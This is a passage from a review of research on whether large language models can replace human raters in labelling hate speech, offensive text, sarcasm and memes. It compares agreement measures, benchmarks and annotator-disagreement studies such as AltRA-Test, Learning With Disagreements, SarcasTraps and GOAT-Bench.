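Real classifiers are harder to rank because their errors follow patterns, which the labeler may share. Suppose 100 of the 300 hateful posts are about women, and a labeler misses all of those but is otherwise perfect. Its kappa with the raters is 0.74, far higher than that of any model in the study. Classifier A misses the same 100 posts and makes no other errors. Classifier B catches all the posts about women but misses 50 other hateful posts. B is better when scored against the raters' labels, with an F1 of 0.91 to A's 0.80, but the labeler's labels give A a perfect 1 and B only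 0.67. A convincing test would use real classifiers, including some that make the same kinds of mistakes as the model judging them.

### More labels, and another kind of text

Most of these tests used English and a yes-or-no question. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students gave each comment one of six labels: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. Half of the comments were labelled not hateful. The researchers tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, telling each to answer as a person with a particular identity, such as a woman, a Hindu or a journalist.

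Kappa ranged from 0.02 for the smallest Llama model to 0.81 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the model and the identity it was given. Model size was a poor predictor of kappa. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.70 and 0.75, while the much larger Mixtral scored between 0.08 and 0.18. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had reached 0.3 to 0.5 on Li's English comments, stayed below 0.25. It also changed its labels for 31% of the comments depending on whether it was told that it was a journalist or that it was not one.

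For the better models, F1 was usually between 0.4 and 0.5, much lower than kappa. This is probably because the researchers averaged F1 over the six labels, which greatly lowers the score of a model that recognizes harmless comments but confuses "harmful" with "offensive." F1 rose when they used fewer labels, most of all when they removed "offensive."

Hasan and colleagues classed none of the models as "human-like". On this part of their test, a model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85 to earn that grade. No two raters reached a kappa that high in the three datasets that Piot and colleagues used, so the best Bangla models' scores are less disappointing than the grade makes them seem.

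*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judged text written by three small models. The small models answered 984 prompts chosen to provoke harmful replies. Students working in pairs rated the three replies to each prompt from 0 (not harmful) to 3, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B rated them on the same scale.

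The researchers compared the ratings using rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't correct for chance, so it isn't comparable with kappa. The models overlapped more with each other (0.70 to 0.79) than with the students (0.53 to 0.60). A second model may therefore agree with the first even when people would disagree with both.

How far the models fell short of people is harder to measure, because each pair of students gave only one joint rating. On 85 prompts that two experts also rated, the students' overlap with the experts was 0.66. Claude's overlap was 0.67 with the students but only 0.57 with the experts. The models rated fewer replies harmful than the students did, the opposite of the over-flagging that Li and Zhang observed.

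### Is the model as good as one more rater?

A kappa of 0.34 or an accuracy of 80% doesn't show whether a model could replace a rater, because people don't match the majority perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a direct comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining raters.

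Suppose Ana and Ben call a comment offensive, Carla doesn't, and the model does. With Carla left out, the model agrees with both remaining raters and Carla agrees with neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, Ben and Carla disagree, so the model and Ana each match one of them and both get a point for the tie.

The test then measures how often the model does at least as well as each rater, and how often each rater does at least as well as the model. Because models are cheaper, it subtracts an allowance from the rater's figure, from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. The model beats a rater if its figure is significantly higher than the rater's reduced figure, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

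None of the study's ten datasets concerned hate speech, but the results show that accuracy can be misleading. GPT-4o passed the study's test on a word-association task with 16 possible answers, although it matched the majority on only 38% of items. People disagreed so much on this task that 38% was competitive with a typical rater. GPT-4o failed the test on choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, even though it matched the majority 68% of the time.

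A model can pass the test without representing all of the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible model always gives the majority's answer. Such a model would do at least as well as every rater on every item but would never express a minority view.

The test also requires a small, stable group of raters who each label many of the same items, which rules out most large hate speech datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three people's labels for each text, measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures agreement again. By default, a model passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.72 among people, disagreement is 0.28, so alpha may fall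 by no more than 0.028.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including recent models from Google and OpenAI but none from Anthropic. When they told the models to reason step by step, no model passed the test on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. The table shows alpha for two other datasets. ConvAbuse covers abuse in conversations with chatbots, and DICES-350 covers whether such conversations are safe.

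| Panel | ConvAbuse | DICES-350 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Two people and Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Two people and Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.12 |

On ConvAbuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people about as well as another person would. On DICES-350, the same model reduced agreement, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model, slightly increased it. Across all datasets, models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. In most passes, the panel with a model agreed more closely than the panel of three people.

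Passing shows only that a model's labels are similar to the raters'. If the model and the raters share a prejudice or misread the same kind of joke, the test can't reveal it. For one dataset of photographs, Omar and colleagues could check their pass-or-fail results against known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Hate speech allows no equivalent check, because the raters' judgment is the only standard.

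### Why the results vary so much

The choice of benchmark probably matters most. The newer models that Wang and Song tested scored 95% to 97% on HateCheck, while all the models in Omar's test failed on Measuring Hate Speech. Models from the same year can seem nearly perfect or inadequate depending on the benchmark. The labels of HateCheck's short sentences are almost undisputed, but raters often disagreed about the real comments in Measuring Hate Speech.

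Base rates also distort comparisons of F1 scores. Only 12% of the comments in Li's test were hateful, so flagging all of them would have given an F1 of 0.21 for hateful comments. ChatGPT scored 0.39, well above that. Mixtral's F1 on Latent Hatred was higher, at about 0.68, but flagging everything there would have given 0.67.

ChatGPT's results differed depending on whether it was asked if a comment was "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". Li and colleagues asked all three questions about every comment, so differences between websites or topics can't explain the gaps.

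Larger models do better on average, but the exceptions are too large to judge a model by its size without testing it. The choice of prompt dramatically affected some older models, such as Mixtral, but in Omar's test it mattered less than the choice of dataset. The pass rate was 35% with step-by-step reasoning, 37% with a plain question and 41% with a majority vote over several prompts.

A website that is replacing Perspective therefore can't learn from published scores whether a model will agree with the site's own raters, but it can find out by running a fairly small test. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts with at least three human labels each were often enough for their test, though yes-or-no labels require more. They recommend using the test only if the raters' alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1.

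## Texts on which people disagree

When raters disagree about a text, a model that gives a single answer will contradict some of them. Whether to count that as the model's mistake depends partly on why the raters disagreed.

### Four reasons for a split vote

*Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examined why the five raters disagreed on 2,574 tweets from MD-Agreement. A linguist read each tweet and chose the most likely cause.

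- **Difference in values (66%).** Everyone understands "2nd wave about to be a bitch", but people differ on whether the swearing is offensive.
- **Ambiguous text (20%).** A tweet may be sarcastic, or may repeat someone else's words without making that clear.
- **Missing context (14%).** "Dude this guy is serious?" doesn't reveal who the man is or what he did.
- **Careless error (12 tweets).** A rater labeled a harmless line about art as offensive.

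These shares are rough. A second linguist agreed only moderately with the first on the causes (kappa of 0.59), and about 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. The linguists also had to infer raters' values from the tweets, for example from a divisive topic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) criticizes this for treating a fact about the raters as a property of the text. Careless errors are probably undercounted, because on a contested tweet they look like opinions. Gordon and colleagues estimated that 18% of the votes on closely divided comments in Civil Comments were careless errors.

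It is more reliable to go back to the raters:

| Source of disagreement | How to detect it | Should a model reproduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careless error | The rater changes the answer when asked again, or fails questions with known answers | No |
| Ambiguous text | Raters' explanations show that they read the text differently | Yes, as uncertainty about the meaning |
| Missing context | Answers converge once raters see the thread or learn who wrote the text | Only if the model lacks that context too |
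| Difference in values | Raters agree on the meaning and still give different answers | Yes, if the labels are meant to record opinions |

Raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments shown in context, classified their own disagreements. They originally gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted differing answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because raters read a comment in different ways, which they recognized as valid.

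Disagreement caused by missing context is easy to mistake for a difference in values. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur. If a model is told who wrote the slur, it shouldn't reproduce the uncertainty of raters who weren't told. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) adds that raters also disagree when their instructions don't settle the case, and recommends rewriting those instructions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so there is little reason for a model that enforces a clear policy to reproduce it.

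### Twelve models on 10,753 tweets

To test how models handle such texts, Lu and colleagues asked 12 models, mostly from 2024, whether each tweet in MD-Agreement was offensive. The prompt defined offensive language and asked for a yes or no. The researchers compared the answers with the majority label separately for each level of agreement among annotators. The last two rows of the table follow from the vote counts and are not in their paper.

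| Labeler | Unanimous (4,535 tweets) | Four to one (3,156) | Three to two (3,062) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 76.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.0% | 62.4% | 54.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.2% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| Never flags | 80.9% | 64.7% | 54.6% |
| One randomly chosen panel member | 100% | 80% | 60% |

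When a five-member panel splits three to two, a randomly chosen member agrees with the majority 60% of the time. GPT-4o did as well as a randomly chosen member on both kinds of divided tweets, and worse only on the unanimous ones. The fall in accuracy on ambiguous cases therefore doesn't establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with them because they miss nuances that people understand.

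Even that shortfall may not be real, because a panel member's own vote helps decide the majority, and a sixth person would match it less often. If 90% of people would call a tweet offensive, five raters will all say so 59% of the time, but a sixth would still disagree one time in ten. But the weaker models do have a problem. At all three levels, GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate than a labeler that never flags anything.

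Lu and colleagues also found that models tend to call unclear tweets offensive. They report an accuracy of only 45.8% on tweets that two of the five raters had found offensive. Their accuracy and F1 figures can be combined to work out how often each model flagged tweets with a given number of offensive votes:

| Offensive votes out of five | One panel member | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
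| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 29% | 36% | 54% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 51% | 63% | 73% |
| 3 | 60% | 59% | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| 5 | 100% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

On tweets that divided the panel, Llama and GPT-3.5 flagged offensive language much more often than people did, and Claude somewhat more often. GPT-4o flagged it almost exactly as often as a panel member would. The prompt may explain some of the over-flagging, since its definition of offensive language included any profanity. The models also disagreed with each other. On tweets with a three-to-two split, the kappa between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 was only 0.28.

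### Are the models overconfident?

The claim that the models are overconfident comes from a separate test. Lu and colleagues questioned 11 of the models repeatedly at five temperatures (randomness settings) from 0 to 1, and treated the share of "offensive" answers as the model's confidence. The table compares that confidence with the soft label by mean squared error (the average squared difference) and rank correlation. The figures for a panel member again follow from the vote counts.

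| Measure | Labeler | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mean squared error | One panel member | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Rank correlation | GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation | One panel member | 1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o's results get worse as agreement falls, but so do those of a single person, who does slightly worse than GPT-4o on divided tweets. The correlation for three-to-two splits was bound to be low, because the soft labels there are all either 0.4 or 0.6. The squared error, for its part, rewards hedging. A labeler that gave every tweet the average soft label, 0.34, would have an error of 0.109 over the whole dataset, which is lower than GPT-4o's 0.114, even though it would not distinguish one tweet from another.

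The models rarely changed their answers, which is better evidence of overconfidence. Even on three-to-two splits, the kappa between a model's repeated answers stayed above 0.75. For a model that flags half the tweets, this means two runs differ on fewer than one tweet in eight. People are less consistent on close calls, where the Civil Comments raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time.

Sampling at several temperatures makes a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. At temperature 0 it will always answer yes. At 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it will answer yes 84%, 69%, 63% and 60% of the time. The average is 75%, which overstates the model's confidence by 15 points. With only five answers, the result is also very noisy. Reading the probability directly would be better where the provider reveals it, and Lu and colleagues plan to try this.

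Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, avoided most of these problems in a study of everyday moral dilemmas. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, about 32 on average. They tried temperatures 0 and 1 and reported the results for 1, which were better. For the GPT models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas. Models often gave the same verdict on a dilemma nearly every time they were asked. Drawing the answers from a mix of ten models reduced the gaps only to 22 and 30 points. Although the topic is different, these results support the view that asking a model repeatedly doesn't reveal how divided people are.

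A model can also be right to be confident about which side has the majority when people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of a text on which 60% of people take one side. A model that is 100% sure that this side has the majority is correct. Its confidence is misleading only if someone reads it as a prediction that everyone agrees.

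### Scoring a prediction of the votes

Researchers can test whether a model can predict disagreement among people by asking it for the soft label and scoring its answer. Suppose three of five raters call a tweet offensive, so the soft label is 0.6, and a model predicts a share *q*.

Cross-entropy is −[0.6 × ln *q* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*)]. It heavily penalizes a model that gives a low probability to an answer some raters chose. The Manhattan distance adds the gaps for both answers, |0.6 − *q*| + |0.4 − (1 − *q*)|. Lower is better for both measures.

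| Predicted share | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | Right | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Wrong | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | Right | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | Right | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | Right | Infinite | 0.8 |

The predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 are equally far from the truth, but cross-entropy gives a better score to 0.3, which gets the majority wrong. Cross-entropy also gives a perfect prediction a score of 0.67 here but 0 on a unanimous tweet, so its scores can't be compared between datasets with different amounts of disagreement. The Manhattan distance gives 0.3 and 0.9 the same score, and a perfect prediction always scores 0.

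On graded scales, the Manhattan distance ignores how far apart the answers are. If every rater gives a text 2 out of 6, predicting that they will all say 3 gets the same distance as predicting that they will all say 6. The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps the votes would have to move, which is one in the first case and four in the second.

### Asking for the split

Ni and colleagues compared asking a model what share of raters would give the positive label with asking it for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. They tested models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Asking for the share came closer to the raters' actual split in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons, but did better in only 28% of the comparisons on predicting the majority label.

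Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers did worse on divided texts than ordinary models from the same families, outperforming them in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's output focused on the guidelines and treated them as if all raters would apply them in the same way, while V3's output took people's different backgrounds into account. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step improved their results, so reasoning itself may not be the problem.

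Good predictions were still rare. On the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of Gab posts labeled for hate speech, the best language model's estimate of the share of raters who called a post hateful was off by 13.5 percentage points on average. DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on thousands of these posts and the raters' votes, was off by 11.5. On the posts Ni and colleagues selected as the most divided, where at least a third of raters were in the minority, the best language model was off by 17 points and DeBERTa by about 26. Answering "50%" for every one of those posts would have been off by less than 17 points.

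### What examples and training change

Lu and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers with examples. They gave GPT-4o one or more pairs of labeled tweets, each with one offensive and one inoffensive tweet. The most accurate combination, a unanimous pair and a pair with three-to-two votes, raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.9%. Most of the gain came from tweets with four-to-one votes. On tweets with three-to-two votes, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.6%, but the squared error rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20.

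Training had a larger effect. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 84.2% after training on tweets from all three levels of agreement, slightly above that of GPT-4o with examples. On three-to-two splits, it rose from 54.1% to 64.4%. Training only on three-to-two splits brought the model's confidence on such tweets closest to the votes, but its overall accuracy reached only 74.0%.

The researchers credit the mixture of agreement levels for the best results. But they took 1,800 tweets from each level, so the mixed training sets were apparently two or three times as large as the single-level ones, and some of the gain may come from the extra data. The training also helped little with other texts. Training on a single level raised accuracy on Latent Hatred, the dataset of implicit hate, from 58.9% to at most 59.4%. The models probably learned what MD-Agreement's raters consider offensive more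 than how to recognize offensive language in general.

### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, researchers have run three public competitions, called Learning With Disagreements, for systems that predict how raters will split. The first included only one subjective task, judging humor, and few teams took part.

The second, which Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, covered only hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive text. It used MD-Agreement, ConvAbuse, a set of Arabic tweets and a set of English tweets about Brexit. Thirty teams entered, mostly with small models related to BERT. The two leading teams trained their models on the soft labels instead of the majority vote, but so did some of the weakest teams. None of the seven best teams published a paper explaining its system.

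The best cross-entropy on MD-Agreement was 0.472. Based on the vote counts, a perfect prediction would score about 0.34 and predicting the average share for every tweet would score about 0.65, so the winners closed a little over half of that gap. Even with training, the 14 best systems got the majority label wrong on 46% of the most divided texts across the four datasets.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third competition, which had datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, but none on hate or offense. The organizers replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances, and added a second task, predicting each rater's individual answer. Fifteen teams took part.

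Systems using large language models came first and second overall. The winner, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's own data. To predict a rater's answer, they put as many of that person's earlier answers in the prompt as would fit, then combined the predictions for all the raters into a soft label. The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also prompted a model with each rater's earlier answers.

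On the irony dataset, which has about 18,800 short exchanges in nine languages, Sorensen and Choi measured how much each part of their system contributed:

| System | Manhattan distance from the soft label | Wrong about individual raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| Without details such as the rater's age and gender | 0.430 | 29.5% |
| With only one of the rater's earlier labels | 0.448 | 30.5% |
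| Without training on the competition's data | 0.486 | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B with neither kind of training | 0.507 | 33.6% |
| Always the most frequent answer | 0.518 | 31.6% |

Without the extra training, Gemma was worse at predicting individuals' labels than a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer, even though it was given their earlier labels. The full system beat the baseline by only 2.7 points, and no other team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin on this task.

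Small models remained competitive. A system built on XLM-R, a multilingual model related to BERT, tied for first place at predicting the soft labels for irony, with a distance of 0.428. A BERT-based system was best at predicting individual raters' labels on the two smallest datasets, in which the same four people had labeled the texts and explained their answers.

Every rater in the third competition's test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the answers of new people, such as website users who have never labeled anything.

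## Sarcasm, humour and memes

Sarcasm is one reason raters disagree about a text, because a sarcastic remark means something other than what it literally says. Some researchers ask raters and models whether a text is sarcastic. Others ask whether it is hateful, and consider sarcasm only as a way to express hatred or mock it. A text can be either sarcastic or hateful without being both, as these examples from *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) show. They come from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish website where users post short entries under a shared title.

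| Title | Entry | Hateful | Sarcastic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish and Greek soldiers swearing at each other | Trash talk is better than fighting | No | No |
| Whether Freemasons or Jews run the world | The people in charge are really the minibus and taxi drivers | No | Yes |
| A message for Afghans and Pakistanis | They are dishonorable and should get out of the country | Yes | No |
| The invasion of Caddebostan Beach by Syrians | The war tired them out, so why shouldn't they enjoy the beach? | Yes | Yes |

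The joke about taxi drivers makes fun of a conspiracy theory, so a model that treats sarcasm as a sign of hate would wrongly label it hateful. A model would miss the hostility in the comment about the beach if it took the sympathetic wording literally.

### What the author meant and what readers understood

Most datasets record either what the author meant or what readers understood, but not both. When every reader takes a sarcastic compliment as sincere, whether "sarcastic" is the right label depends on which of the two is being recorded.

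In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) recorded how sarcastic people considered their own replies and how sarcastic others found them. For their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, they described 72 situations to 188 people and asked what they would say. In one, a friend gives you a watering can for your birthday, but you have no plants. One person answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." After answering everything, people rated their own replies from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic). Another 872 people then used the same scale to rate the replies, and four or six of them judged each one.

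To compare the corpus with yes-or-no datasets, Jang and Frassinelli counted ratings of 4 ("somewhat") and above as sarcastic. By that rule, 31% of the 7,040 replies are sarcastic according to their writers and 34% according to the observers. The totals are close, but they don't show whether writers and observers rated the same replies as sarcastic.

The full ratings, which Leonardelli and colleagues used in the third Learning With Disagreements competition, contain information that even a soft label loses. Suppose four observers rate one reply 3, 3, 4 and 4, and four others rate a second reply 1, 1, 6 and 6. Both replies get two "sarcastic" votes out of four, and both average 3.5. But the first group nearly agrees that its reply is mildly sarcastic, while the second group is split between opposite readings. The scale also separates slight disagreements between author and observers from real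 misunderstandings. The yes-or-no labels differ if the author rates a reply 4 and observers rate it 3, and they differ in the same way if the author rates it 6 and observers rate it 1.

Jang and Frassinelli trained three small models related to BERT on the yes-or-no version. When the models were given the situation, their F1 was 0.72 to 0.73 on observers' labels and 0.67 to 0.68 on authors' labels. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that models are like observers, who can't see a speaker's motives. Some of the gap may instead come from noise, since an observer label combines several people's ratings and an author label comes from one person.

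A model can also score low against authors' labels because few of the texts are sarcastic. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tested ChatGPT on tweets that their authors had labeled and on debate forum posts that readers had labeled. ChatGPT's precision was 35% on the tweets and 68% on the posts. Its other scores imply that only about 14% of the tweets were sarcastic, compared with half of the posts. It wrongly flagged about 25% of the sincere tweets and 38% of the sincere posts, so its lower precision on tweets came from the rarity of sarcasm among them, not from a greater tendency to see sarcasm that the authors hadn't intended.

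The label "sarcastic" also covers different things in different datasets. The sarcasm tends to be aggressive in the debate posts, self-deprecating in the tweets, and friendly in Jang and Frassinelli's corpus. A BERT model trained on debate posts had an F1 of 0.77 on other debate posts but no more than 0.46 on any of the other datasets.

### Judging sarcasm from a transcript

People often signal sarcasm with their voice or face, which a transcript leaves out. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of scenes from MUStARD++, a collection of TV clips. GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.675 against the human labels, and two versions of Llama 3.1 reached 0.64 and 0.62. On average, GPT-4o correctly labelled 67% of the sarcastic and non-sarcastic lines, compared with 50% for guessing.

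This result is modest, but the comparison was unfair because the raters could watch the clips, and some of their labels depend on gestures or facial expressions. Even with the video, people found the task hard. In the original MUStARD, the smaller dataset that MUStARD++ extends, the two raters' kappa was only 0.23 for most of the clips and 0.59 for the rest. The score of 0.675 is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o recognizes sarcasm that people express in writing.

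The researchers then used GPT-4o and the larger Llama model to label 11,024 utterances from a podcast. The models disagreed on 2,884 of them, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. Two doctoral students in phonetics listened to the disputed utterances and labeled them again. The kappa between the students was 0.58, and a third person settled their remaining disagreements. The students read the models' explanations first, which may have influenced them, as ChatGPT's explanations influenced the raters in Huang's study. The researchers did not check the 8,140 utterances on which the models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared stayed in the dataset.

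In a trial on MUStARD++, a classifier that used both text and sound had an F1 of 0.71 when trained on human labels and 0.62 when trained on GPT-4o's labels. When people corrected only the disputed labels, the F1 was 0.67, which recovered a little over half of the loss.

### Hate in sarcastic form

For SarcasTraps, Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected 479 entries about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees. Three raters, including both authors, labeled each entry separately for hate and for sarcasm. They worked out what a sarcastic entry really meant before deciding whether it was hateful. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76 for hate and 0.66 for sarcasm, and they then resolved nearly all their disagreements by discussion.

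The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B whether each entry was hate speech. They also tested smaller models trained on existing Turkish hate speech datasets, including BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT. The share of harmless entries flagged is calculated from the scores in the paper, and the rows for flagging every entry are calculated from the number of entries of each kind.

| Labeler | Form of entry | Hateful entries caught | Harmless entries flagged | F1 |
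| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain | 99% | 26% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sarcastic | 82% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 98% | 42% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sarcastic | 76% | 60% | 0.62 |
| BERTurk | Plain | 79% | 15% | 0.83 |
| BERTurk | Sarcastic | 37% | 14% | 0.48 |
| Flags everything | Plain | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Flags everything | Sarcastic | 100% | 100% | 0.64 |

On sarcastic entries, GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than flagging everything, and Llama did slightly worse. GPT-4.1 still caught most of the hate, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm. BERTurk flagged no more harmless entries than before, but it missed most of the sarcastic hate. A forum that replaced a small classifier like BERTurk with GPT-4.1 would catch more sarcastic hate but also remove more harmless sarcasm.

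Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that the two language models often mistook sarcastic political comments for hate speech. The choice of texts may have contributed to these errors. The researchers looked for titles likely to attract hostility, so even the harmless entries are about tense subjects, which models over-flagged in earlier tests without any sarcasm. The sarcastic entries are also not rewrites of the plain ones, so their subjects may explain some of the drop in performance. Testing the models on sarcastic versions of the plain entries, with the meaning unchanged, would measure the effect of sarcasm more directly.

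### Five yes-or-no questions about memes

A meme's joke often depends on combining a picture with a caption that would be harmless alone. *GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models that can read both images and text. The researchers assembled 6,626 memes from existing datasets and asked one of five questions about each: is this meme hateful, misogynistic, offensive, sarcastic or harmful? GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, did best of the 11, with an average macro F1 of 0.70. The researchers later added newer models, including GPT-4o (0.71) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.65). The table compares the accuracy of these two newer models with the accuracy of never flagging anything, calculated from the label counts.

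| Question | Memes | Never flags | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful? | 2,000 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 69.5% |
| Misogynistic? | 1,000 | 50.0% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Offensive? | 743 | 59.0% | 62.1% | 56.1% |
| Sarcastic? | 1,820 | 50.0% | 78.8% | 68.8% |
| Harmful? | 1,063 | 58.2% | 66.0% | 53.9% |

The models recognized misogyny well, but on offensiveness they did only slightly better, or even worse, than if they had never flagged a meme. The difference may come from the memes rather than the word "offensive", because each question used a different set. The memes for the offensiveness question all concerned the 2016 US presidential election, while those for the sarcasm question were tweets with pictures.

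Each meme in GOAT-Bench is labelled for only one question, so the benchmark can't show whether a sarcastic meme is also hateful, or whether sarcasm makes hate harder to spot. Lin and colleagues also lost degrees of harm when they merged the original labels "very harmful" and "somewhat harmful" to fit the yes-or-no format. They had a linguist recheck the labels, which had come from hashtags or moderators, and kept only the memes whose labels the linguist agreed with. This probably removed mistakes, but it would also have removed memes that people reasonably interpret in different ways. They treated ambiguous answers from models as failures to make a nuanced judgment, although "it depends" could be the best answer to whether a joke is offensive.

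Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, let 12 open models express such doubts by answering "neutral" when a tweet could be either sarcastic or sincere. The 2,409 tweets came from a corrected version of the dataset that GOAT-Bench used for sarcasm. The models often answered "neutral", and their verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt. For one picture of icy conditions, one model read the caption as ironic gratitude and another read it as a literal warning. But the dataset gives only a yes-or-no label for each tweet, so the test couldn't show whether the models were unsure about the same tweets as people.

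Some of GPT-4V's mistakes were failures to understand a joke. One meme shows Adolf Hitler with a caption complaining about an expensive gas bill. GPT-4V called it a relatable joke about household expenses and missed the reference to the gas chambers. In Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*, four older models all failed to recognize that a meme mocking a child with cancer was hateful. A correct label isn't always evidence that a model understood the meme. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but in its explanation it objected to a harmless stock phrase and ignored the reference to a shooting range.

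### Giving models the background to a joke

A model may miss such references because it doesn't connect a picture with its history. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) describes CROSS-ALIGN+, a system meant to supply that background. It identifies people, objects and symbols in a meme and looks them up in public databases. It might find, for example, that far-right groups have used the cartoon character Pepe the Frog. The researchers also trained the models to separate abusive memes from similar harmless ones and to produce short explanations.

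They tested eight small open models on the five GOAT-Bench questions. The models' average macro F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.59 without the system and from 0.66 to 0.72 with it. The table shows the best of them, Qwen2.5-VL, next to GPT-4o's scores from Lin and colleagues.

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL alone | Qwen2.5-VL with CROSS-ALIGN+ | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful? | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
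| Misogynistic? | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Offensive? | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Sarcastic? | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Harmful? | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With the extra facts and training, a small model did better than GPT-4o on everything but sarcasm. However, the paper reports an average F1 of 0.72 for the full Qwen system in the main results but 0.64 in a later test of what each part contributes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

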